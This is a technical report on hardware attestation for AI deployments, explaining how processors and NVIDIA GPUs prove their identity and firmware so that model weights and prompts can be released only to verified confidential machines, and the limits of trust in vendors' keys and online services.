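# Operational limits of hardware attestation for AI deployment: key management, vendor trust and the cost of continuous verification

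## What attestation is and why AI operators use it

In hardware attestation, a processor signs a statement identifying itself and the firmware and software it started with, so that someone elsewhere can decide whether to trust it with a secret. AI companies use it mostly when they rent servers with GPUs (the chips that do most of the arithmetic) to run language models they have trained. The company has to put the model's weights (the numbers that training produced) on the server and send users' prompts through it, and it would prefer that the server's owner not read either.

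Ordinary encryption protects the weights on disk and the prompts on the network. But the processor needs both in readable form while it works, and anyone who controls the host operating system or the hypervisor (the program that splits one physical machine into several virtual ones) can read them in memory. Cohere's *Confidential Computing Primer*, written for customers of its language-model services, describes this as the remaining gap for data "in use".

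Newer processors can block the host from accessing a virtual machine's memory. A company running AI on someone else's server cannot inspect the machine to confirm that this protection is on. Attestation gives the company evidence it can check, instead of relying only on the owner's word.

### The parts of an attestation

The first part is the hash, a short number of fixed length computed from a file of any length. The common SHA-256 function produces a 256-bit hash. Changing one character of the file changes the hash, and nobody knows a practical way to build a second file with the same one. A hash of a piece of firmware, software or configuration is called a measurement, and the hash it should match is its reference value. Measurements can nest. Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025) describes a service in which the processor hashes the firmware, the core of the operating system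 and a small start-up program. The start-up program contains the hash of the main file system and checks the file system against it, so the processor's single measurement covers the whole base system.

A dishonest host could send the company the right number while running something else. A digital signature prevents this. The signer keeps a private key and publishes a matching public key, which anyone can use to check that the holder of the private key signed exactly this message. In attestation, the private key belongs to the chip. NVIDIA fuses one, called the device identity key, into each GPU at manufacture, where software, firmware and the host cannot access it. The key that signs a device's reports, called the attestation key, can be different. According to Meta, AMD's server processors derive their attestation key from a fused secret and the version numbers of their firmware, so a chip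 rolled back to older firmware signs with a different key.

The company still needs a reason to believe that a public key belongs to a genuine chip and not to a program imitating one. Certificates, which are signed statements of who holds a public key, provide that reason. The manufacturer certifies the chip's key with an intermediate key, and certifies the intermediate key with a root key. The root certificate is signed only with the root key itself, so the chain of certificates ends there, and whoever checks it must already trust the manufacturer. WhatsApp's app, for instance, has AMD's root key written into its code.

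A host could record a valid report, change the software and then replay the old report. To prevent this, the verifier sends a nonce, a fresh random number, which the chip must include in what it signs. Most designs also include in the signed report the hash of a public key that the protected machine has just generated. Without that hash, the report would show that a sound machine exists somewhere, but not that the encrypted connection ends in it.

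The protected machine is usually a confidential virtual machine, whose memory the processor encrypts and isolates from the host. Intel sells this feature as TDX and AMD as SEV-SNP, and many documents use the broader term "trusted execution environment", or TEE. The GPU needs separate protection, which NVIDIA's confidential mode provides by blocking the host's access to GPU memory and encrypting the traffic to and from the GPU. On the H100, the data-centre GPU that Meta uses, this mode does not encrypt the memory itself, so Meta relies on the chip's packaging, the speed of the memory interface and the locks on access. The H100's confidential mode became generally available in June 2024, according to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, a survey of trusted computing and AI (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026). That probably explains why most AI services that depend on it are so recent.

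The trusted computing base is all the hardware, firmware and software that must work correctly for the protection to hold. Engineers want it small because a flaw in any component can undo that protection. The *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025), from the French cybersecurity agency ANSSI, lists a smaller trusted computing base among the main benefits of confidential computing, but warns that the technology has vulnerabilities and lacks security certifications.

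Small is relative, though. For its encrypted service, Cohere's *Security Model* puts these on the list:

- the processor and the GPU, with their firmware
- Intel's attestation service
- the pipeline that builds the virtual machine's image
- the software containers and the policy that governs them
- the customer's own computer

Attestation removes the need to trust Cohere, the cloud provider or the network, as intended. But some of the manufacturers' firmware is closed source. Attestation can confirm that this firmware is genuine and identify its version, but outsiders still cannot read its source code.

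Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* sets a wider trust boundary, which includes the host's operating system in the trusted computing base. Apple does not want to rely on the processor's isolation alone, partly because information can leak through side channels such as timing. It also commits to opening the whole trusted computing base to inspection. This approach requires trust in more components but relies less on any one of them.

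### Three roles and one request

The field's vocabulary comes largely from Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues' *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, which the Internet Engineering Task Force published in 2023. *RATS Architecture* distinguishes three main roles. The device, called the "attester", produces evidence, which consists of the signed report and its certificates. The verifier checks the evidence and issues a result. The relying party acts on the result. The roles need not be on separate machines, and one program can fill two of them.

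Suppose the company from the opening case has sent its encrypted weights to the rented server and kept the decryption key. When the server starts, a program inside the confidential virtual machine requests the key from the company's key server, which sends back a nonce. The processor signs a report on the virtual machine, and the GPU signs a report on itself. The program then sends both reports to the key server with their certificates.

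The key server forwards this evidence to a verifier, which may be a service that a manufacturer runs or software that the company runs itself. The verifier follows the certificates up to the root, checks the signatures and the nonce, compares the measurements with the reference values and returns a result. The key server, as relying party, then applies the company's own rules. It might accept this week's version of the software and refuse last month's, even though both are genuine. If the result satisfies these rules, the key server encrypts the key so that only the attested virtual machine can decrypt it, and sends it. Sending a key on this condition is called key release. The server's owner relays all these messages and can block them, but cannot read the key or the weights.

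Birkholz and colleagues call this order of events the background-check model, because the relying party receives the evidence and asks the verifier to check it, as an employer might have an applicant's background checked. In their passport model, the device first sends its evidence to the verifier, then receives a signed result that it can show to any relying party that asks.

According to Cohere's *Remote Attestation*, the company's encrypted service uses both methods, depending on the processor. On AMD machines, a program on the customer's side checks the evidence directly. On Intel machines, the virtual machine fetches a token from Intel Trust Authority, Intel's verification service, and the customer's program checks the token. Either way, the program refuses the connection if the check fails.

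A customer on the Intel path sends no nonce to the deployment and relies instead on the token's short life, which Cohere puts at a few minutes. Intel's signature lets a third party confirm the record later. On the AMD path, the customer's program signs its record with a temporary key, and Cohere concedes that an outsider cannot verify the record afterwards. This difference may not matter to a customer who only wants to protect today's prompts. But a customer who must show an auditor next year where the prompts went has a reason to prefer Intel's path, though it requires trusting one more service.

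### Who uses it, and for what

Model owners want to keep their weights from being copied. Anthropic's two main reasons for adopting what it calls confidential inference are the security of model weights and the privacy of users. Developers also have a commercial reason to use attestation. They have mostly protected their models by serving them only through their own cloud interfaces, but many business customers want to process data in environments they control. NVIDIA presents attested servers as a way to meet both needs, with the developer sending an encrypted model to the customer's site and releasing the key only to a machine that passes attestation. Google has taken a step in this direction. NVIDIA announced that customers with strict rules on data can run Google's Gemini models on NVIDIA hardware in their own data centres.

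The protection is also under most strain in this setting, because the party the developer wants to shut out has the server in its own building. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* lists physical attack among the things the design does not cover. Birkholz and colleagues note that a verifier often has good reason to trust only devices in a physically secure place. A model owner who rents from a large cloud provider can rely on the provider's guards and reputation, but has much less to rely on when shipping to a customer's basement.

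Customers want their prompts kept private, including from the company that runs the model. Meta's Private Processing lets WhatsApp users ask an AI model to summarize their unread messages, and Meta says it cannot access those messages in the process. The phone acts as both verifier and relying party. It sends a nonce, checks the report from an AMD processor up to AMD's root key, and only then sends the request, encrypted to the attested machine. During start-up, that machine checks any GPU it uses and shuts down if the check fails.

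Apple made a comparable promise in 2024 for servers built on its own chips. In June 2026 it announced that it was extending the system to Google's data centres, with Intel processors and NVIDIA GPUs. For components that could leak user data if compromised, Apple requires software attestation that rests on at least two independent vendors, so that a failure at one manufacturer should not be enough to expose that data. Apple said it would phase in the full set of protections over a summer preview.

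Cloud operators use attestation on their own machines because a firm with a very large fleet cannot assume that every server runs the software it deployed, and insiders with administrator rights are a threat. Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) describes a service that runs Gemini models on Google's own AI chips, called TPUs, instead of GPUs. Google's servers attest to one another before they exchange user data. Google gives a secret key only to servers that pass, and users' devices connect only to servers that can show they hold it. Users therefore rely largely on Google's internal check, which gives them weaker assurance than verifying a chip manufacturer's signature directly but is simpler to operate.

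Outside inspectors want to confirm an operator's claims without taking over its systems. Meta records the hash of each software release in a log that Cloudflare maintains, and a user's phone rejects any server whose software is missing from the log, so Meta cannot quietly give one user a special version. Researchers can examine the logged programs, but the models and their standing instructions stay private. Google also publishes hashes of its server programs, but in November 2025 it still listed outside inspection of the attestation evidence as planned for later releases. Some proposals would give governments a similar role in checking compliance with rules on AI compute.

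### Identity and starting state

NVIDIA defines attestation as confirmation that systems are authentic, unmodified and "operating as intended". The mechanism establishes the first two, at least for the components it measures and at the time it measures them. It does not establish that a system is operating as intended, because a report only identifies a chip and lists what the machine started with. NVIDIA describes the check as typically a one-time event at start-up. A new nonce proves that the chip signed the report just now, but the launch measurement in the report may be weeks old.

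Operators usually want to know more than which program is running, starting with how it behaves. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) reports that the security firm's audit of Meta's WhatsApp service found 28 issues, eight of them severe enough that attackers could have bypassed its privacy guarantees. Attestation does not reveal such flaws, because a flawed program's hash is stable and matches its reference value every time. It also does not reveal that a program was deliberately written to log users' prompts, a case that NVIDIA explicitly leaves outside the protection.

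The certificates in an attestation report link a chip to its manufacturer, but they do not establish which building or country the chip is now in. The report also does not show how a model is used. Two customers can start the same model server on the same kind of GPU and produce identical measurements, then ask the model for entirely different things.

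## How one GPU server is attested, step by step

A server with one GPU produces two attestation reports, one from its main processor and one from the GPU. A relying party needs the processor's report first because the GPU's report arrives through software in the confidential virtual machine, and there is no reason to trust that software until the processor has attested it.

NVIDIA has published only an outline of the GPU's part in attestation. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026), by a team from IBM Research and Ohio State University, fills in much of the rest. The team added logging to NVIDIA's open-source kernel driver (the operating-system component that controls the GPU), intercepted calls in NVIDIA's attestation tools and compared the results with the company's patents. Their server had eight H100s, but its version of confidential mode did not support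 several GPUs together, so their observations describe a single H100.

### The processor's report

When the confidential virtual machine starts, the processor hashes its initial contents. Intel's (2026) documentation for its Trust Authority service includes a sample attestation result for a TDX machine. The result contains that first hash, four registers to which later stages of start-up can add their own hashes, and the nonce and public key that the machine supplied. It also records whether debugging is switched on, because debugging would let the host look inside the machine.

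Another field contains a rating of the processor's firmware. In the sample, the rating is "OutOfDate", with six Intel security advisories attached, but the service still issued the token. Intel's signature therefore means only that Intel checked the evidence. The relying party still has to decide whether to send secrets to a processor with that rating.

The measurements of the virtual machine need to cover NVIDIA's kernel driver, because the driver holds the keys that protect its traffic with the GPU. The driver opens a session with the GPU using the standard Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM), and the two agree on a shared secret from which they derive all of these keys. Gu and colleagues list 44 such keys for an H100. A modified driver could leak all of them even if the GPU itself were sound.

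### Five certificates and a derived key

A verifier now asks the GPU to identify itself. The verifier may run inside the virtual machine or somewhere else, but the request goes through the driver either way. It gets back a chain of five certificates, listed here from the bottom up:

- The attestation certificate contains the public half of the attestation key. The GPU supplies it, signed with the device identity key.
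- The device identity certificate identifies this one chip. The GPU supplies it too, with a signature from NVIDIA's provisioner authority.
- The provisioner certificate belongs to that authority and comes from the driver.
- The model certificate also comes from the driver.
- The root certificate, which NVIDIA signs with the root key itself, is the last of the three from the driver.

The driver supplies three of the five certificates. This does no harm for the provisioner and model certificates, because each carries a signature from the certificate above it and altering either would break the chain. The root has no certificate above it, so a compromised driver could supply its own root with a consistent set of certificates underneath, and every signature would check out. The verifier therefore discards the root it receives and uses a copy it already holds. It then checks the chain from the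 device identity certificate upward and queries NVIDIA's online service to find out whether any certificate has been revoked.

If the verifier runs inside the virtual machine, its copy of the root is one more file that the processor's measurements have to cover.

The attestation key is not itself fused into the chip. The GPU computes it by mixing a fused secret with measurements of its firmware, which can be written as

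attestation key = f(fused secret, firmware measurements)

where f stands for a derivation inside the closed part of the GPU. As on AMD's processors, a change of firmware therefore gives a different key, and that key needs a new attestation certificate. The verifier can test this link directly: NVIDIA's *GPU Claims*, which documents the fields of a verifier's result, includes one for whether the firmware identifier in the certificate matches the one in the report.

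Some of this account is still reconstructed. In a 2023 talk, NVIDIA's engineers said that one of the GPU's internal security processors performs attestation, but the company's patents describe a different one doing so. Gu and colleagues could not determine which is right for the H100. They argue that the difference doesn't affect security because both processors are inside the trusted boundary, which seems correct for a relying party. They also do not specify which firmware measurements go into the key.

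### Sixty-four records

Once the chain has passed, the verifier asks for the report, which the GPU signs with the attestation key. The report contains 64 records. Each contains the measurement's type, its size, and a hash of one component, such as a piece of firmware or a configuration. A separate block identifies the versions of the driver and of the VBIOS, the boot firmware stored on the GPU board.

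The hashes let an outsider identify which firmware version the GPU is running. The GPU refuses to run firmware that NVIDIA has not signed, but NVIDIA has signed many versions over the years, including some with known flaws, so a valid signature is not enough to identify the version.

To interpret them, the verifier reads the driver and VBIOS version identifiers and fetches the Reference Integrity Manifest for each from NVIDIA. Each file has its own signature and certificate chain, and the verifier again supplies the root from its own copy. It then merges the two files into one list of reference values and compares each record in the report with that list. A record can have more than one allowed value. The verifier also checks that the two files do not both have an active value for the same position, which would make it unclear which one applied.

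The verifier uses the version identifiers in the report to choose which reference files to fetch. A GPU with last year's firmware is therefore checked against last year's reference values and matches them, unless NVIDIA has withdrawn the file. A match shows only that the firmware is a genuine NVIDIA release, so a relying party that wants a particular release must specify it. Intel's sample policies specify the exact GPU model, driver version and VBIOS version they will accept.

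The name "driver" measurement is misleading, too. In *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, a user reports that a GPU still passed attestation after they compiled and loaded a modified kernel driver for an unrelated experiment. The user had assumed that the driver's reference file contained hashes of the kernel driver, and asked what it did contain, even if the answer could only be vague.

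According to the reply, the GPU runs firmware from the flash memory on its board and from files that the kernel driver loads onto it. The GPU signs measurements of the VBIOS, its fuses and the driver-loaded firmware. NVIDIA's attestation does not check the kernel driver directly. This fits what Gu and colleagues saw, since NVIDIA bundles that firmware with its driver releases and the driver passes it to the GPU during start-up. But the reply does not list which record covers which component. The user also asked whether anyone could reproduce the measurements without querying a GPU, but got no answer.

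So a forum thread is among the better public explanations of what a third of the evidence chain refers to, and outsiders must largely trust the reference values NVIDIA publishes. The processor's attestation has to cover the kernel driver that holds the 44 keys, and it does so only if the virtual machine's image is built to have the driver measured. The user in the thread drew the same conclusion and named two Linux features for this, one that hashes files as the system opens them and one that checks a whole disk against a known hash.

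### One record that fails

Here is a small example with three of the 64 records. The positions, components and shortened hashes are all invented.

| Record | Component | Hash in the report | Allowed values | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | VBIOS code | 91ac | 91ac | match |
| 17 | Security settings | 5d02 | 5d02 or 7be8 | match |
| 31 | Firmware loaded by the driver | c3f7 | 08b1 | no match |

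Even if the verifier finds no problem with the other 61 records, it still returns a failure. In version 3 of NVIDIA's format, the fields for the certificate chain, the report's signature and the nonce are all positive, because a genuine GPU has just signed the report. But the measurement field is "fail" and the overall result is "false". There is no partial pass, and one would make no sense, because an attacker may need to alter only one component.

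Version 1 of the format, as NVIDIA's remote service returns it, also lists the positions that failed and both values for each. An operator would see record 31, with c3f7 where the reference file has 08b1. The version 3 list has no such fields, so the result alone shows that something differed but not where.

Neither version shows the cause, because the hash of a malicious file looks as random as the hash of a harmless but unexpected one. An operator would probably suspect a botched update first, often correctly, but the relying party should withhold the key whether the file is malicious or harmless.

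When every check succeeds, the user can set the GPU to its READY state so it can start work. According to NVIDIA, the driver uses this state to track whether the machine has passed attestation. If someone sets the state back to zero, the driver fails to load, and the only remedy is to reset the entire virtual machine.

READY is a switch inside the virtual machine that keeps honest software from using a GPU that nobody has checked. It proves nothing to a remote model owner, who needs the evidence itself or a signed result from a verifier.

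Gu and colleagues also examined a confidential GPU from the host's side by reading the entire 16 MB address range that exposes its control registers. The share of fields returning non-zero values fell from 7.94% in ordinary mode to 0.02% in confidential mode. That left 1,042 fields, whose purpose NVIDIA has not documented. This is good independent evidence that confidential mode hides most of what a host could otherwise see. The team also found that some information about commands remained exposed to the host, which a passing attestation does not indicate.

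### Combining the two results

A relying party could collect the processor's and GPU's results separately and compare them itself, or it could use Intel Trust Authority to combine them. With Intel's service, a client program in the virtual machine gathers both sets of evidence and sends them to Intel Trust Authority, which verifies the TDX evidence and forwards the GPU evidence to NVIDIA's Remote Attestation Service. NVIDIA returns a signed result. Intel checks the signature and places the result inside its own token, so the relying party receives both results in one document. In the sample, the token expires five minutes after issue.

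NVIDIA describes a different arrangement, in which its own service verifies both the GPU's report and the measurements from an AMD or Intel processor. Both arrangements can work, but a relying party should find out which one its provider uses, because a different company signs the processor's result in each.

Intel also offers a GPU-only check, but warns that it is not a complete confidential-computing solution. Its optional local verifier replaces the call to NVIDIA's attestation service, though it still needs NVIDIA's reference values and certificate status.

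The combined token does not by itself show that the GPU is attached to the virtual machine, because a shared nonce shows only that both chips answered the same request. The relying party therefore depends on the measured software in the virtual machine to collect evidence from the GPU that the machine is actually using. This seems a modest assumption on a server with one GPU, but it becomes harder to manage as the number of devices grows.

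### Eight GPUs in one server

Large models often do not fit in one GPU's memory, so server makers connect several GPUs through NVLink, NVIDIA's fast link between GPUs, and switch chips called NVSwitches. Each extra device can be replaced or tampered with, and each link can be tapped.

For the H100 and H200, NVIDIA offers a mode called Protected PCIe, named after the standard connection between a processor and its GPUs. The mode assigns all eight GPUs and four switches to one confidential virtual machine and extends attestation to the switches, so a verifier has twelve devices to consider besides the processor. It encrypts traffic between the processor and the GPUs. Gu and colleagues learned from an NVIDIA presentation that it leaves traffic between GPUs unencrypted for performance reasons.

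A model owner who accepts this mode is trusting that nobody is tapping the links inside the server. This assumption is hardest to accept when the server is in a customer's building.

The next generation, Blackwell, removes this weakness. NVIDIA now supports confidential computing across up to eight GPUs on its HGX B200 and HGX B300 servers, with encryption on NVLink. Corvex (2026), a cloud company, announced in March that it had put HGX B200 systems into production with encrypted links and Intel's combined attestation of processor and GPUs. Its press release gives no test results.

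Intel's service accepts evidence from up to eight GPUs in one request. It returns one overall result and separate findings for each GPU. In one of Intel's samples, the first GPU passes, but the second fails because its driver and VBIOS versions do not match the reference files, so the overall result is false. Intel suggests that the relying party use the individual findings to decide whether to quarantine a GPU or take it offline.

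The server's configuration can limit that choice. A strict policy refuses the key to the whole server if one GPU has missed an update. A lenient policy has to ensure that the virtual machine never uses the GPU that failed attestation, which is difficult if all eight GPUs belong to the same virtual machine. For confidential containers, which run packaged applications in small confidential virtual machines, NVIDIA's *Supported Platforms* requires every GPU on the host to be in confidential mode and assigned to the same virtual machine.

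The rules vary with the software setup. The 580 series of drivers introduces support for several confidential virtual machines on one server, each with a single GPU, according to NVIDIA's *Trusted Computing Solutions Release Notes*. The B300, which NVIDIA describes as supporting eight GPUs, is not on the container list. The table below summarizes the position by autumn 2026.

| System | GPUs in one protected machine | Links between GPUs |
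|---|---|---|
| H100 and H200, ordinary confidential mode | 1 | none in use |
| H100 and H200, Protected PCIe | 8, with 4 switches | not encrypted |
| HGX B200 | 1, or up to 8 | encrypted |
| HGX B300 | up to 8 | encrypted |
| RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell Server Edition | 1 | none in use |
| Vera Rubin NVL72 | 72, with 36 processors, as NVIDIA describes it | encrypted |

NVIDIA's *Hardware (Host) and Platform Software Requirements* warns that support status "changes quickly" and refers readers to a separate compatibility matrix for current combinations. An operator planning a purchase should check the exact GPU, VBIOS, driver and deployment method there. Knowing the GPU architecture is not enough, because NVIDIA's small DGX Spark computer contains a Blackwell GPU but does not support confidential computing, according to *Confidential computing support for DGX Spark / GB10*, another thread on the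 company's forum.

### Whole racks

The largest models run across many more than eight GPUs. In January 2026, NVIDIA announced the Vera Rubin NVL72, a rack with 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs. VentureBeat reported that the rack encrypts every connection among them. NVIDIA describes the rack as one security domain and as the first rack-scale trusted execution environment, which implies that its earlier Grace Blackwell racks did not provide one, whatever protection their individual chips offered.

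These are the manufacturer's claims about a new product, and NVIDIA's own engineers have been more reserved about how to attest it. In the summary of a talk at a confidential-computing conference in June, Nertney and Gilson (2026) described attesting dozens of GPUs, processors and switches "as a unified trusted system" as a challenge. They mentioned a solution for several connected machines but also listed problems that the industry has yet to solve. One is how to bind separate components together so that an attacker cannot relay a report from a sound device elsewhere or substitute one device for another. The same problem arises with one GPU and one processor, but here it involves more than a hundred devices.

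They also list inconsistent implementations across manufacturers and gaps in the standards for attestation policy. Until these problems are solved, a relying party that spreads a model over several servers should expect to attest each server and to separately protect the network between them.

NVIDIA has added an arrangement called Confidential Bare-Metal, in which an AI company controls an entire dedicated host on someone else's premises. The owner of the premises is outside the trusted boundary, but NVIDIA notes that the AI company's own host software and administrators are inside it. The steps above assume a virtual machine that the host cannot read. With Confidential Bare-Metal, the evidence would also have to cover the host's software.

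### Accelerators from other makers

NVIDIA sold the first commercial GPU with confidential computing, according to Gu and colleagues. Academic groups had already proposed designs for GPUs in 2018 and 2019, but they could not alter NVIDIA's hardware, and one group had to test its design by emulation. Others have since built versions for different kinds of AI accelerator, where they had more freedom to change the hardware.

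It is much less clear whether a customer can get comparable attestation on accelerators from AMD, Google or AWS. AMD's SEV-SNP attests its server processors and the virtual machines on them, but not an AMD GPU in the same server. Google's TPU servers attest to one another, as described earlier, but in late 2025 Google had not yet opened the evidence to outside inspection. On AWS, proof that a virtual machine started with the right software does not identify the accelerator attached to it.

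A buyer can ask each of these companies whether the accelerator itself holds a fused key and signs its own report, and whether a customer can obtain the certificates and reference values needed to check that report. An answer that covers only the virtual machine leaves out the chip that will hold the model's weights.

Common standards may eventually make the answers easier to compare. Intel and AMD are both adding support for a scheme in which a trusted component on the processor's side checks a device's identity and measurements, then passes the evidence to the confidential virtual machine, which decides whether to accept the device. An accepted device can read the virtual machine's memory directly, and the PCIe connection itself encrypts the traffic. The protocols are not NVIDIA's own, so any accelerator maker could adopt them, but they are very new. Linux first supported the encrypted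 connection and device authentication in version 6.19, in February 2026. With NVIDIA's 590 series drivers, both Hopper and Blackwell GPUs still exchanged encrypted data through a shared area of ordinary memory.

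## Dependence on the manufacturer's certificates, firmware and online services

A relying party that checks an NVIDIA GPU has to trust what NVIDIA signs and usually has to reach NVIDIA's servers during the check. An operator can reduce its dependence on the servers with money and engineering, but it is much harder to stop depending on the signatures, because NVIDIA gave the GPU the identity being checked.

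Intel and AMD play a similar role for their processors. A customer whose server has an Intel processor and an NVIDIA GPU must trust both companies to have done their work properly, since a failure at either can expose the model's weights.

### Four powers

NVIDIA certifies devices, signs their firmware, publishes the reference values and answers status queries. A mistake, a stolen signing key or a government order can make any of these functions unreliable.

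The manufacturer's most important power is certifying devices. A verifier accepts any chip whose device identity key has a certificate from NVIDIA's provisioner authority. NVIDIA could mistakenly certify a key that also exists outside the chip. Someone who stole the provisioner's signing key could certify a key held by an ordinary program, which could then sign reports with the correct measurements for a GPU that does not exist. A government could get the same result by ordering NVIDIA to issue the certificate. The confidential virtual machine would load the weights onto the fake GPU because every check had passed.

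An outsider would have little chance of noticing a bad device certificate. Web browsers address a similar risk by requiring website certificates to appear in public logs, where site owners can spot certificates they never requested. A log of device certificates would help in the same way, but it would also show competitors how many GPUs NVIDIA makes. Waiting for a bad certificate to expire isn't practical. In Intel's sample result for two Blackwell GPUs, the device certificates expire on 31 December 9999.

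Signing firmware gives NVIDIA control over what the GPU runs. Manufacturers commonly sign firmware that contains a flaw, then release a new version after they learn of it. The chip's signature check can also be faulty. ANSSI cites a 2024 report by Google's security team of a weakness in how AMD processors verified their microcode, which is low-level internal firmware.

Someone who stole NVIDIA's firmware-signing key could make a genuine GPU run modified firmware, but the hash of that firmware would match none of NVIDIA's reference values. The GPU should then fail attestation, unless the modified part is the one that does the measuring. To get past the verifier, the thief would also need the key that signs the reference files. Those files have their own certificate chain, but outsiders cannot see how well NVIDIA separates the two keys. A government can remove this safeguard by ordering NVIDIA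 both to sign a special version of the firmware and to publish a matching reference value.

A wrong reference value can cause verification to reject valid firmware or accept firmware it should reject. If NVIDIA publishes a hash that matches nothing, every GPU with that firmware fails and customers complain the same day. An extra allowed value causes no failures, so nobody has a reason to investigate. Requiring a particular driver version does not protect a relying party from an extra value, because a record can have several allowed values for the same version.

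A relying party could keep the reference files it has approved and compare them with what the service returns later. A changed file for an old version would be suspicious, and both copies would carry NVIDIA's signature. Outsiders can also watch for new releases, because NVIDIA lets anyone download a list of all its reference-file identifiers without logging in. The list would not reveal a file whose contents had changed under the same identifier. A customer whose first copy was already altered would have nothing to compare it with unless customers exchanged copies.

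Someone with the status service's key could report a revoked certificate as good but could not create a new GPU identity. The sample status response in NVIDIA's *API Documentation* includes a signing certificate valid for three years, until 31 October 2026, so a stolen key could stay useful for a long time. Customers would notice a false "revoked" response at once because their machines would stop working, but a false "good" response would cause no disruption to alert them. A government could also order NVIDIA not to revoke a certificate, which would likewise cause no visible change.

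NVIDIA also decides how its verifier treats borderline cases. It marks the reference files of pre-release drivers with a "certificate hold" status, a kind of revocation. According to NVIDIA's *Releases*, its remote service passed GPUs with such drivers until December 2024, and since then has passed them only if the client asks. The new default is better, but before the change, a relying party that checked only the overall result accepted GPUs with pre-release drivers, perhaps without knowing it.

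### What outsiders can inspect

Outsiders could worry less about these powers if they could examine what NVIDIA signs, but Gu and colleagues give three reasons why they mostly cannot. First, NVIDIA has published high-level overviews of confidential mode but no specification, and some of the engines that enforce it appear publicly only as labels in diagrams. Second, the kernel driver and attestation tools are open source, but most of the rest is inside the GPU or available only as compiled programs. Third, the system is complicated because NVIDIA added protection on top of many older ways of moving data and had to keep existing software working.

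The patents contain more detail than the white papers, but NVIDIA's lawyers wrote them to cover as many designs as they could, so they are a poor guide to the design NVIDIA built.

Working from outside the manufacturer, the team scanned an H100's control registers, the small storage locations through which software sets and reads the state of the hardware. In confidential mode, nearly all the reads returned zero, but the host could still read 1,042 fields, or 0.02%, that have no public documentation.

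Those fields may well be harmless. The host needs some access to manage the GPU, and NVIDIA has acknowledged that it leaves a limited set of registers open for this. The scan cannot settle the question, because a zero could mean either that the GPU is hiding a register or that no register exists at that address, and reading registers does not show which ones the host can write to. Gu and colleagues ask NVIDIA to explain what the open fields do and why they need to be open.

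Closed software also limited the rest of their analysis. They identified six paths by which data travels between the virtual machine and the GPU. They could not judge the secrecy or integrity of the path used by CUDA, NVIDIA's platform for running programs on its GPUs, because the main components are closed source. This is a large gap because AI software does its work through CUDA.

Outsiders may have to repeat much of this reconstruction for each new generation of NVIDIA GPUs. The team's reading of the kernel driver suggests that NVIDIA moved part of the start-up sequence to a different security processor from Blackwell onward.

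Processor makers have faced similar complaints. *Understanding Trust Assumptions for Attestation in Confidential Computing* (2022), a two-page conference paper, calls Intel's attestation "poorly specified" and attributes this to a deliberate strategy of not revealing what users must trust. That motive is only the writers' belief, and Intel may have improved its documents since.

Formal certification could substitute for public inspection, as it does for bank cards, by having an independent laboratory examine the closed parts. But ANSSI found in October 2025 that none of the confidential-computing platforms from AMD, Arm or Intel had been evaluated under Common Criteria, the main international scheme for testing security products. The scheme also had no standard set of requirements for attested remote execution. According to ANSSI, trust in these products rests on the vendors' documentation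 and on researchers who look for vulnerabilities.

### Three online services

Even a relying party that accepts all this still needs answers from NVIDIA's servers. NVIDIA divides the work among three services.

| Service | What it supplies | What fails if nobody can reach it |
|---|---|---|
| Remote Attestation Service (NRAS) | A signed result after checking the GPU's evidence | Remote attestation, including Intel's combined check |
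| RIM service | The reference files for each driver and VBIOS version | Comparison of measurements, unless the verifier has its own copy |
| OCSP service | The revocation status of certificates for GPUs and reference files | Confirmation that the certificates are still good |

NRAS calls the RIM and OCSP services while it checks a report, according to Yeluri, Yoon and colleagues from Intel and NVIDIA. An outage of either service can therefore stop remote attestation even if NRAS is running normally.

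Using Intel's service on top adds another point of failure. If NRAS is down, slow or erratic, the service returns an error instead of a token, so the relying party does not even get the result for the processor. A long delay can have the same effect, because the nonce may expire before the check is complete. Intel recommends that client software retry, which helps with a brief fault but not an outage of several hours.

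A model that is already running has its decryption key and should keep working during an NRAS outage. A server that restarts or is added for capacity during the outage cannot get its key. If a whole building loses power and NRAS is down when the power returns, the operator has no service until NVIDIA fixes the problem.

When only the status service is down, the verifier can either refuse every machine or accept machines whose certificates NVIDIA may have recently revoked. If it refuses them, NVIDIA's outage becomes an outage for the operator too. If it accepts them, anyone who can block the status query can get around revocation. Refusing is the safer default for a server in someone else's building, where the host controls the network.

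It is hard to say how often any of this happens. NVIDIA's status page lists the three attestation services separately. From 27 May to 10 June 2025 it recorded one incident, a general problem with the NGC cloud platform on 10 June that took two hours and 40 minutes from the first notice to resolution. The notice did not mention attestation. Two weeks is too short to estimate reliability, so an operator who needs an availability figure should get one in a contract.

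### API keys, terms of use and device data

The services have been open to users without an account, but NVIDIA announced that from 15 August 2025 all three would require an API key, a secret string that identifies the customer. In the same notice, it wrote that it would limit the rate of requests without a valid key after that date, which implies that the services would still accept them.

Later evidence suggests that the hard requirement did not take effect on time. NRAS had been checking keys since January 2025, but it processed every request whatever the outcome. On 5 August, ten days before the deadline, NVIDIA changed how clients send the key, and operators who sent keys had to update their software. In March 2026 NVIDIA's *Deployment Guide* still called the key "currently an optional step" that would become mandatory in the future. Intel's documentation of June 2026 also treats it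 as optional, but warns that requests without one may be throttled and have no guaranteed level of service.

As of mid-2026, NVIDIA was apparently not rejecting requests that lacked a service key, though it may have been slowing them down. An operator in production should still get a key. According to NVIDIA's *Authentication Key Generation*, one key covers all three services and the customer chooses when it expires. Once NVIDIA makes keys mandatory, an operator who forgets to renew one could lose all three services on the same day.

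The services' endpoints are open, but the licence terms limit how customers may use them. NVIDIA's terms for the free tier (NVIDIA, 2025) allow only internal use for testing, development and research, and "not in production". The free tier comes as is, with no support or service-level agreement. The NVIDIA *API Documentation* for the RIM service also requires a commercial licence to include the software in a paid service. A company could run a paid product on the open endpoints for months and learn that it lacked the necessary licence only when it needed support.

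NVIDIA's *Introduction* to NRAS discloses that when customers query the service, the company also collects their IP addresses and the certificates that uniquely identify each GPU. NVIDIA says it deletes this data when it no longer needs it to run the service, secure it or fix faults. The free-tier terms also list the device's identity "key pair" among the data, which is probably loose drafting, since the private key is not supposed to leave the chip.

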